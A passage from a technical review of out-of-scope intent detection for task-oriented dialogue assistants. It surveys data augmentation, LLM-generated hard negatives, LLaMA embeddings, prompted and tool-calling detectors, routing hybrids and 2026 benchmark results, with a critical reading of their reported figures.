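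The failed attempt to rebuild the original system is weak evidence against it, because the rebuilt autoencoder barely worked. The failure does suggest that the method is hard to get running.

### Borrowing sentences from other datasets

In *GOLD*, Chen and Yu (2021) start with a small set of real OOD requests, equal to 1% of the in-scope training data. For each one, they find 24 similar sentences in other datasets, such as Quora questions and casual chat. They swap each sentence into the original conversation in place of something the user said. They keep the result as a training example only if at least two of three existing detectors classify it as OOD. They then train a classifier on the real and borrowed examples to separate in-scope requests from OOD ones.

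The table gives AUROC on STAR, ROSTD and FLOW. FLOW is a set of task-oriented dialogues in which some labels mark requests outside the system's scope.

| Training | STAR | FLOW | ROSTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| best detector with no OOD training | 0.800 | 0.722 | 0.982 |
| GOLD, random sentences | 0.853 | 0.769 | 0.998 |
| GOLD, similar sentences | 0.868 | 0.802 | 0.999 |
| all labelled OOD examples | 0.987 | 0.893 | 1.000 |

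GOLD keeps most of its lead over the ordinary detectors when the borrowed sentences are random. Much of its performance appears to come from the real OOD requests. When Chen and Yu halved the number of real requests and doubled the borrowed sentences to keep the total the same, one score on STAR fell from 0.389 to 0.198. They label the score AUROC, but its size matches their results for the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages OOD precision over all levels of recall. Also on STAR, training with about 220 real requests and several thousand borrowed sentences did not match training with the full set of 1,248 real requests.

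Borrowed sentences can be too far from the supported requests or too close to them. On STAR, the same score was 0.272 when the borrowed sentences were medical questions and 0.219 when they were unlabelled requests from STAR itself, most of which are supported. Chen and Yu conclude that the best examples lie close to the boundary between supported and unsupported requests.

The vote among the three detectors works against this, since it excludes any near OOD request that two of them mistake for in-scope. But removing the vote made results worse, because some borrowed sentences were in scope. A filter built from existing detectors can't reliably distinguish these sentences from near OOD requests.

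### Hard negatives written by language models

A hard negative is an OOD request that closely resembles a supported one. A language model can easily write fluent ones, without the broken sentences that earlier generators produced. In *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification*, Li, Larson and Leach (2024) found that classifiers missed such requests more often than general OOD requests, and that adding them to the training data improved detection of both kinds. This improvement is encouraging because training on far examples, such as Wikipedia sentences, has not reliably helped with closer requests.

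Both results depend on the generated requests being truly OOD. Suppose the bank asks a language model for hard negatives for bill_balance, whose code reads out the amount of a bill, and gets these two:

- "why is my electricity bill so high"
- "is my electricity bill over a hundred dollars"

The first is useful because hearing the amount would not answer it, even though it shares its subject and most of its words with supported requests. The second looks just as different from "how much is my electricity bill", but the amount answers it completely, so it belongs to bill_balance. A good check for each candidate is whether the user would have what they wanted after the label's code ran.

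Keeping the second request as an OOD example would damage the classifier. If 100 bill_balance requests and 50 wrongly labelled ones have the same embedding, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives bill_balance a probability of 100/150, or 0.67. A system with a threshold of 0.70 would then reject all 150. In a test set, the same labelling error would make hard negatives look harder than they are.

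A language model asked to negate a request can return one with the same intent. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (2024) reports that GPT-4, when asked to negate "are there restrictions for carry-ons on Delta", returned "are there no restrictions for carry-ons on delta", which has the same intent. The researchers then wrote a few negated intents by hand for each original intent and asked the model to rewrite requests to fit one of them. A bank could similarly list services it doesn't support, such as explaining a price rise, and then ask a model to write requests for each.

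Software can reduce the work of checking every result against a long list of intents. *How DDAIR you?* (2026) uses Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B to write extra examples of supported intents from two to five real examples per intent. It then compares the embeddings of the generated and real requests to find ambiguous ones. The same comparison could flag hard negatives that are suspiciously close to a supported intent, but a person would still have to judge them, because good hard negatives are also close to supported intents.

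### When the test requests differ from the training examples

Training on OOD examples helps mostly with inputs that resemble those examples. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as an extra OOD class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the extra class. Hamsters and mice correspond to near OOD requests in dialogue.

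*Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* shows the same dependence in reverse. Its extra-intent classifier was trained on near requests and missed most of the far ones.

Outlier exposure trains a network to be unsure about a wide range of unusual inputs, which can also make it worse at recognising unusual examples of the classes it knows. Li and colleagues trained one network normally on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and another with outlier exposure, using a broad collection of other pictures. The second network was better at detecting most kinds of new class, though not handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. But its accuracy on altered pictures of the known classes was more than 10% lower.

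The equivalent for the bank is a supported request in odd wording, such as "whats the damage on the electric this month". Zheng and colleagues found that their generated sentences did not reduce in-scope accuracy, and OodGAN lost less than a point on ROSTD. But those test requests came from the same collections as the training data, so they test unusual wording only mildly. Developers who use outlier exposure should keep a separate set of oddly phrased supported requests and check that the system still accepts them.

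Li and colleagues consider an extra class the most natural remedy, but only if its examples share a common structure and represent the inputs the system will encounter. They think these conditions are often unrealistic, as with self-driving cars. Near OOD requests are a more favourable case. A bank, for example, knows which services it offers outside the assistant, and its human agents hear what customers ask for. It can therefore predict questions about due dates, joint accounts and price rises far more easily than everything customers might say about other subjects.

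A list of unfamiliar requests for training will never be complete. Suppose a detector misses half of 900 near requests, and new training examples cover the topics of 70% of them. If recall rises to 90% on those topics and stays at 50% on the rest, the number wrongly accepted falls from 450 to 198. About two thirds of the remaining errors are on topics the new examples don't cover.

Requests that developers foresee also don't have to share one "none of these" class. Due-date questions have a common structure, so they could form their own intent, with a reply explaining that the assistant can't give due dates and where to find them. The classifier would learn that intent like any other, and the customer would get a more useful reply than a general fallback. A confidence or distance score would still be needed to detect the requests that no one predicted.

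## Large language models as detectors

Developers can use a large language model to detect out-of-distribution intents in two ways. The model can replace BERT or RoBERTa as the encoder, in which case the detector still computes a distance score from the embeddings and compares it with a threshold. Alternatively, developers can list the intents in a prompt and have the model name one or decline. The model's answer is then the decision, so there is usually no score to adjust.

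### Embeddings from LLaMA

Liu and colleagues took embeddings from Meta's 2023 LLaMA models, which range from 7 to 65 billion parameters. LLaMA processes text from left to right, so they used the last token's vector as the embedding because only it can reflect the whole request. They applied the same scores to near and far cases. The cosine score was the request's highest cosine similarity to any in-scope validation request.

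In the far tests, the known data were film review sentences or newsgroup posts, and the OOD texts came from other datasets. Without fine-tuning, cosine and Mahalanobis distance both had an AUROC of about 0.99 or higher at every model size. A large model was not necessary, since RoBERTa without fine-tuning reached 0.998 on the newsgroup posts, matching the smallest LLaMA.

For the near tests, Liu and colleagues kept half of CLINC150's 15 banking intents and used the other half as OOD, then did the same with travel. These are the results for cosine distance without fine-tuning:

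| Model | Banking AUROC | Banking FPR95 | Travel AUROC | Travel FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.891 | 58.7% | 0.887 | 73.8% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.903 | 51.4% | 0.922 | 73.0% |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.910 | 42.4% | 0.928 | 52.3% |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.956 | 20.0% | 0.976 | 7.6% |

Larger models did much better here, though most of the AUROC gain on banking came from the last step, from 30 to 65 billion parameters. With Mahalanobis distance, the 30B model did slightly worse on banking than the 13B model. Even the largest model accepted one in five near out-of-distribution banking requests, compared with under 1% of far texts. It needed four 80 GB GPUs to run.

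Liu and colleagues explain the success of cosine distance by how evenly the embeddings spread out. They measure this with the average cosine similarity between pairs of requests:

A = |Σ cos(h_i, h_j)| / (n² − n),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different requests. On the banking requests, A was 0.9992 for RoBERTa and 0.553 for LLaMA-7B. These averages correspond to angles of about 2 and 56 degrees. RoBERTa's embeddings therefore all point in nearly the same direction, which leaves cosine distance little room to tell them apart.

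This is probably only part of the explanation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so tiny differences in angle can still separate two groups, as RoBERTa's AUROC of 0.998 on newsgroup posts suggests. In addition, Uppaal and colleagues' measurements of RoBERTa showed that fine-tuning widens the cone.

Yet Liu and colleagues also use the narrow cone to explain the errors of their fine-tuned RoBERTa. When bank_balance was a known intent, the model assigned most held-out bill_balance requests to that intent, including "what are my bills this month". A fine-tuned LLaMA-7B usually avoided this error, but still accepted "what is the balance on my bills". With softmax confidence, the AUROC on the banking test was 0.936 for LLaMA and 0.670 for RoBERTa. The RoBERTa figure looks low, since Zhang and colleagues' results with only five examples per intent suggest an AUROC of at least 0.8 on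 their own hand-picked near requests.

### Fine-tuning and intent names

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA generatively, which means that they trained it to write the intent's name after the request instead of adding a classification layer. If the name a consists of tokens a₁ to a_L, training maximises

p(a | x) = p(a₁ | x) × p(a₂ | x, a₁) × … × p(a_L | x, a₁, …, a_{L−1}).

Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B with LoRA on five examples per intent raised its AUROC on banking from 0.891 to 0.962 and lowered its FPR95 from 58.7% to 25.5%, close to the scores of the 65B model without fine-tuning. Using all the training examples lowered FPR95 to 14.7%. Far detection was near its maximum both before and after fine-tuning.

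They also found that generative training harmed detection less than training with a classification layer did, but they compared the two on film reviews, a far test. The same group's follow-up, *Diversity-grounded Channel Prototypical Learning for Out-of-Distribution Intent Detection* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), compared the two training methods on the near tests and added a method that matches requests to intent names.

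This method feeds LLaMA a phrase such as "banking intent of" followed by the intent's name, and uses the resulting vector as the intent's prototype. The vectors that stand for the phrase are themselves trainable. One part of the loss pulls each training request towards its own prototype and away from the others. A second part, the diversity loss, is the average squared cosine similarity between prototypes, which pushes them towards right angles. These are the results on banking with LLaMA-7B:

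| Training | In-scope accuracy, 5 examples | AUROC, 5 examples | FPR95, 5 examples | AUROC, all examples | FPR95, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| generative | 88.2% | 0.962 | 25.5% | 0.964 | 14.7% |
| classification layer | 91.9% | 0.924 | 39.0% | 0.964 | 19.7% |
| name matching | 96.4% | 0.970 | 21.5% | 0.971 | 14.1% |

Name matching helped most with classifying supported requests from few examples. It had a smaller effect on detection, and without the diversity loss its AUROC in the five-example setting was 0.950, lower than with generative training. The detection score is still the similarity to the closest validation request and does not use the prototypes, so the names affect detection only through training. On travel with all the examples, the classification layer had an FPR95 of 1.3%, compared with 4.9% for generative training, so generative training is not better on every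 near test.

### Telling a model how wide an intent is

A prompt can give a large language model information about an intent's scope that labelled requests alone do not provide. It can include intent names, descriptions and examples, each of which guides the model differently.

An intent name such as bill_balance suggests that the user wants an amount, so a model might reject "what day is my water bill due" as a match without seeing any examples of the intent. The names of neighbouring intents also help, since listing bill_due separately implies that bill_balance does not cover due dates.

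Examples show what belongs to an intent but not where it stops. A description can state the limits directly: "The user wants to know how much a bill is. Do not use for due dates, payment history or the reasons for a charge." Developers can write this in a minute and change it without retraining.

Intent names alone often leave the boundary between intents unclear. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, gave 41 models a list of intent names without descriptions or examples. On the MASSIVE voice assistant data, the most common error for 21 of the models was labeling a play_music request as music_query. The models came from many developers, so the likely cause is overlap between the names rather than a defect in one model.

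### Long intent lists

Early prompted models handled short lists of supported intents much better than long ones. In *Beyond the Known*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) tested the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT with a prompt that listed the supported intents and told the model to answer "unknown" if none fitted. They varied the number of supported BANKING77 intents and the number of examples of each, and kept 20 other intents as OOD. For comparison, they fine-tuned UniNL, a nearest-neighbour detector, on the full training data. The table gives OOD recall in percent, except in the last column.

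| Supported intents | No examples | 1 example each | 5 examples each | UniNL | In-scope accuracy, 5 examples each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.6 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 90.9 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 51.7 | 76.8 | 79.5 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| 20 | 48.5 | 62.4 | 65.8 | 87.9 | 88.3 |
| 30 | 30.6 | 54.4 | 47.6 | 78.1 | 92.0 |
| 40 | 31.9 | 45.6 | 32.8 | 77.3 | 86.8 |

With 40 intents and five examples of each, ChatGPT assigned two thirds of the OOD requests, all of which concerned banking, to one of the listed intents. Adding five examples per intent raised in-scope accuracy on the 40-intent list from 67.3% to 86.8%, but OOD recall rose with the first example and then fell. Wang and colleagues suggest that the examples act as noise for OOD detection. Alternatively, the examples may make the model more likely to pick a listed intent. Because the model gives no score, researchers cannot vary a threshold to check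 which explanation is right.

Using a stronger model improved intent classification but barely improved OOD detection. With 20 intents and no examples, GPT-4 correctly identified the intent of 87.5% of supported requests, compared with 74.8% for ChatGPT, but it rejected only 49.5% of OOD requests, compared with ChatGPT's 48.5%.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. Llama 2's OOD recall ranged from 28% to 49% across five prompts. Asking the model for a reason before its answer lowered recall from 49% to 42%.

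In a test with all 150 CLINC150 intents, ChatGPT broke the required answer format for about 8.5% of requests, giving a label that was neither on the list nor "unknown". For example, it labelled a question about prime numbers "math". That label correctly implies that no supported intent fits, but the dialogue system has no code to handle it.

### Intents as tools and a second opinion

In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) removed the format problem by using tool calling, which lets developers give a language model a list of functions to choose from. They made each intent a tool, with example requests in its description, and added a "fallback" tool for everything else. The model had to call exactly one tool, so its answers always came from the list.

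One study tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, on CLINC150, BANKING77, a set of finance requests, and three sets from real assistants in banking, insurance and telecommunications. It held out half the intents in each dataset. The baseline was a small RoBERTa-based sentence encoder with a trained classifier on top, which rejected any request with a confidence below 0.9.

Their hybrid method combines the two models. The small classifier first guesses an intent. GPT-4o then gets that intent's name, up to 45 examples and the new request, and answers yes or no to whether the request belongs. A "no" means rejection. They wrote three prompts for this step:

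- The balanced prompt asks for a neutral comparison.
- The sceptical prompt, which they call OOD-focused, warns about requests that resemble an intent without matching it. One of its examples rejects a request to book a cab under an intent for booking flights.
- The contrastive prompt adds examples from the classifier's second and third guesses, labelled as outside the intent.

The table gives in-scope F1 and OOD recall, in percent, averaged over three runs.

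| Method | BANKING77 | CLINC150 | Real banking assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | 92.7 / 42.5 | 95.9 / 56.0 | 74.7 / 81.7 |
| GPT-4o, names only | 77.2 / 66.0 | 88.5 / 82.9 | 72.9 / 84.9 |
| GPT-4o, 10 examples per intent | 90.6 / 54.9 | 94.8 / 87.1 | 90.0 / 84.3 |
| hybrid, balanced | 93.0 / 62.7 | 95.8 / 96.8 | 87.3 / 84.6 |
| hybrid, sceptical | 89.7 / 84.0 | 90.5 / 99.4 | 81.4 / 94.0 |
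| hybrid, contrastive | 93.3 / 70.7 | 95.5 / 96.4 | 87.7 / 89.6 |

On BANKING77, the sceptical prompt rejected almost twice as many OOD requests as the baseline, but its in-scope F1 was three points lower. This F1 must be calculated on supported requests only, because it could not reach 92.7 if it included the many OOD requests that the baseline assigned to supported intents.

The baseline's low recall is partly due to its threshold. Its OOD F1 on BANKING77 was 61.1, slightly higher than is possible with a recall of 42.5%, even with perfect precision, so one of the figures must be slightly wrong. Together they imply that the baseline rejected almost no supported requests. By the same calculation, the sceptical prompt rejected about 12% of them. A stricter threshold would also have raised the baseline's recall, but Sali and Toraman report only one setting.

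The comparison is fairer on CLINC150 because the two systems rejected similar shares of supported requests, roughly 3% for the baseline and between 4% and 5% for the balanced hybrid. The hybrid's OOD recall was still 41 points higher. On the real banking data, the same threshold of 0.9 rejected about a quarter of supported requests, while GPT-4o with ten examples per intent rejected about a tenth and had slightly higher OOD recall. This gain on private data is also reassuring because GPT-4o may have been trained on CLINC150 and BANKING77, including their intent names.

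Sali and Toraman describe all their tests as near OOD, but a random hold-out on CLINC150 includes many easier cases. BANKING77 is the better near-OOD test, and every method had much lower recall on it. The balanced hybrid rejected 96.8% of OOD requests on CLINC150 and 62.7% on BANKING77. Sali and Toraman attribute the low BANKING77 results to its noisy labels. Because the dataset's intents overlap, models would be marked wrong for some sensible answers, but nobody has measured how much of the gap this explains.

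The yes-or-no question also made the choice of language model less important. In the model comparison on CLINC150 with intent names only, GPT-4o had an OOD recall of 81.3%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1-70B both had about 55%. With the balanced hybrid, all three scored between 95% and 97%. The weaker models evidently find it easier to check one proposed intent than to choose from 75.

The length of the intent list still had an effect, but a smaller one than in Wang and colleagues' tests. With the same held-out CLINC150 intents, increasing the number of supported intents from 37 to 112 lowered OOD recall from 91.0% to 78.1% for GPT-4o with examples, and from 97.9% to 94.9% for the balanced hybrid. On the insurance data, which has about five examples per intent, recall for GPT-4o with examples fell from 87.9% to 63.7% as the list grew from 17 intents to 51.

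Sali and Toraman also tried giving GPT-4o only the five tools closest to each request, plus the fallback. With names only, this lowered OOD recall on BANKING77 from 66.0% to 58.9%. With ten examples per intent, it raised recall from 54.9% to 58.6%. Five bare names may not show how finely the full list divides the subject, and examples would partly make up for that.

If the hybrid's small classifier guesses the wrong supported intent, GPT-4o should answer "no", and the system rejects a request that it could have handled. The three prompts are a crude substitute for a threshold because they give developers only three fixed trade-offs.

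### Sending only the uncertain requests

The hybrid keeps each prompt short. With 45 examples for each of half of BANKING77's intents, every prompt would contain about 1,700 example requests. The hybrid needs at most 45, or somewhat more with the contrastive version, but it still calls GPT-4o for every user request. Other systems call the language model only when the small classifier's prediction seems uncertain.

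Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, built such a system around a DistilBERT classifier already in use at their company. It works in three steps:

1. DistilBERT ranks the supported intents.
2. A clustering method tries to reconstruct the request's embedding from patterns in the training data. A large error means that the request looks unfamiliar.
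3. If the error exceeds a threshold, Llama 3.1-8B gets descriptions of the three top-ranked intents and picks one of them or "out of scope".

One study fine-tuned Llama without collecting any OOD requests. Each training request appeared once with the classifier's top three intents and its correct label, and once with three other intents drawn at random and the label "out of scope". The second kind of example trains the model to answer "out of scope" when the correct intent is not listed. However, random intents are usually unlike the request, so most of these examples resemble far cases more than near ones.

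On requests from the company's own users, this fine-tuning raised OOD recall from 40.3% to 69.8% when every request went to Llama, while OOD precision stayed at about 51%. On three public datasets from live shopping and gaming chatbots, sending the easy requests to Llama, the larger model, did not improve the average F1 over all classes, which was 0.761 when many requests went to Llama and 0.757 when all did.

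The language model can correct only the requests that the router passes to it. On one of the shopping datasets, the router passed on between 70% and 96% of OOD requests, depending on the threshold, and sent the rest straight to the code for a supported intent. Near requests are the most likely to bypass the language model in this way, because their DistilBERT embeddings can closely resemble those of supported requests. Zaera and colleagues do not separate near requests from far ones, so how often this happens to near requests is unknown.

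They also give no response times. Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025), in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, measured them for a similar design. Five copies of BERT classify each request, and a language model takes over if their probabilities disagree too much. Its prompt lists only the likeliest intents, enough to cover 85% of BERT's total probability. These are the average times per request on conversations between a hospital's receptionist robot and its visitors:

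| System | With Mixtral 8×7B | With Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| language model for every request | 1.93 s | 4.04 s |
| BERT, then the language model if unsure | 1.10 s | 2.24 s |
| BERT alone, five copies | 0.07 s | 0.07 s |

Routing cut the average delay by about 45%. If each call took as long as before, the times imply that about 54% of requests still went to the language model, so BERT was unsure about more than half of them. Some users get an instant answer, while others wait two or four seconds.

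The speed gains did not make rejection reliable. On the hospital data, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had an OOD F1 of 0.359 alone and 0.450 with routing and the shortened list. On dialogue from television shows, with 30 intents, it scored 0.351 alone and 0.295 with routing and the shortened list, while BERT alone scored 0.494. Llama 3 scored 0.12 or less in all these settings. The television data are unusually hard, though, and people who had seen ten examples per intent scored only 0.628. None of these language models was fine-tuned for the task, unlike Zaera and colleagues' Llama.

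### Declining when no tool fits

Many newer assistants use a language model instead of an intent classifier. The model gets a list of tools, such as functions that look up a bill or make a payment, and decides whether to call one. A request that no tool can serve is equivalent to an OOD request. For example, if a bank's only billing tool returns the amount of a bill, the model should not call it to answer a question about the due date.

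Unlike an intent classifier, an assistant of this kind can also skip the tools and make up an answer, such as a due date. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) therefore tested several decisions in *When2Call*, including when to call a tool, when to ask a follow-up question and when to admit that it cannot answer with the available tools. They found that leading tool-calling models had considerable room for improvement. Training on preferences between better and worse responses helped considerably more than ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that declining depends partly on training and not only on understanding.

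According to *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), a paper on how reasoning models decide whether to act, the When2Call test set has 3,652 multiple-choice examples and another 300 that a language model grades. The same paper pairs the irrelevance test of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, in which the available tools do not match the user's request, with simple requests that a tool can serve. Without these requests, a model that never called a tool would get a perfect score.

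The labels in these tests record what the assistant should do, but not how close the request is to an available tool. A weather question to a banking assistant and a question about a bill's due date when the tool returns only the amount would both be labeled as requests to decline. A high overall score could therefore hide a gap between near and far cases, as pooled OOD recall does for intent detectors.

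### Results from 2026

Recent studies of intent classification provide little evidence about rejection. Ganesh and colleagues' July 2026 evaluation covers models of up to 9 billion parameters, most of them from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Its main results measure how often a model names the right supported intent. The best model overall, Mistral-7B-Instruct, averaged 66%. No model exceeded 80% on BANKING77, but 32 of the 41 models did on SNIPS, so SNIPS no longer separates good models from mediocre ones.

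Ganesh and colleagues compared the probability each model gave its answer on MASSIVE with how often it was right, which matters to developers considering a threshold on a model's own confidence. Among reasonably accurate models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the smallest average gap, at 0.066. The largest gap among all the models was 0.768. A confidence of 0.9 can therefore correspond to very different accuracy in different models. The researchers did not test whether a confidence threshold would reject the right requests.

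IntentGrasp, a 2026 benchmark, covers newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4. It turns 49 intent datasets into multiple-choice questions. This format measures how well a model chooses among the listed intents, which is a different skill from noticing that the right one is missing.

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (August 2026) tests how well models reject OOD requests. On CLINC150's own OOD requests, Anthropic's Claude had a recall of 85.6%, compared with 58.1% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa and 36.4% for a classifier based on word counts. The paper attributes Claude's lead to its knowledge of the world.

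However, the two models were compared at different operating points. Their reported F1 scores, 85.0 for Claude and 73.0 for RoBERTa, imply OOD precision of about 84% and 98%. RoBERTa therefore rejected very few in-scope requests, and a stricter threshold could have raised its recall. Podolskiy and colleagues' RoBERTa rejected about 90% of OOD requests while accepting 95% of in-scope ones. On the full CLINC150 test set, Claude's figures would mean accepting about 96% of in-scope requests, so a well-tuned RoBERTa looks roughly as good.

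Claude's clearer advantage was that it could handle new intents without retraining. On a second application with different intents, the fixed RoBERTa got every request wrong because it could only output its old labels. Claude scored about 94% on both applications, using a new list of intents in its prompt for the second. A bank that adds a bill_due intent could likewise edit the prompt and avoid the retraining that made models worse at rejecting out-of-distribution requests in Prajapati and Pushp's experiments.

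There appears to be no published test that compares near and far requests on current frontier models. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, the only 2026 paper covered here that scores the two separately, examines a language model's internal features instead of its answers. GPT-4o's 54.9% recall on BANKING77 is a poor guide to how current models would perform, since GPT-4o had about twice GPT-3.5's OOD F1 on that dataset when given only intent names. Zhang and colleagues' banking and credit card datasets would suit a near-far test because they include both kinds of request for the same supported intents. The models may have seen those public requests in training, so a convincing test would also need new ones, and it would have to report how many supported requests each model rejects.
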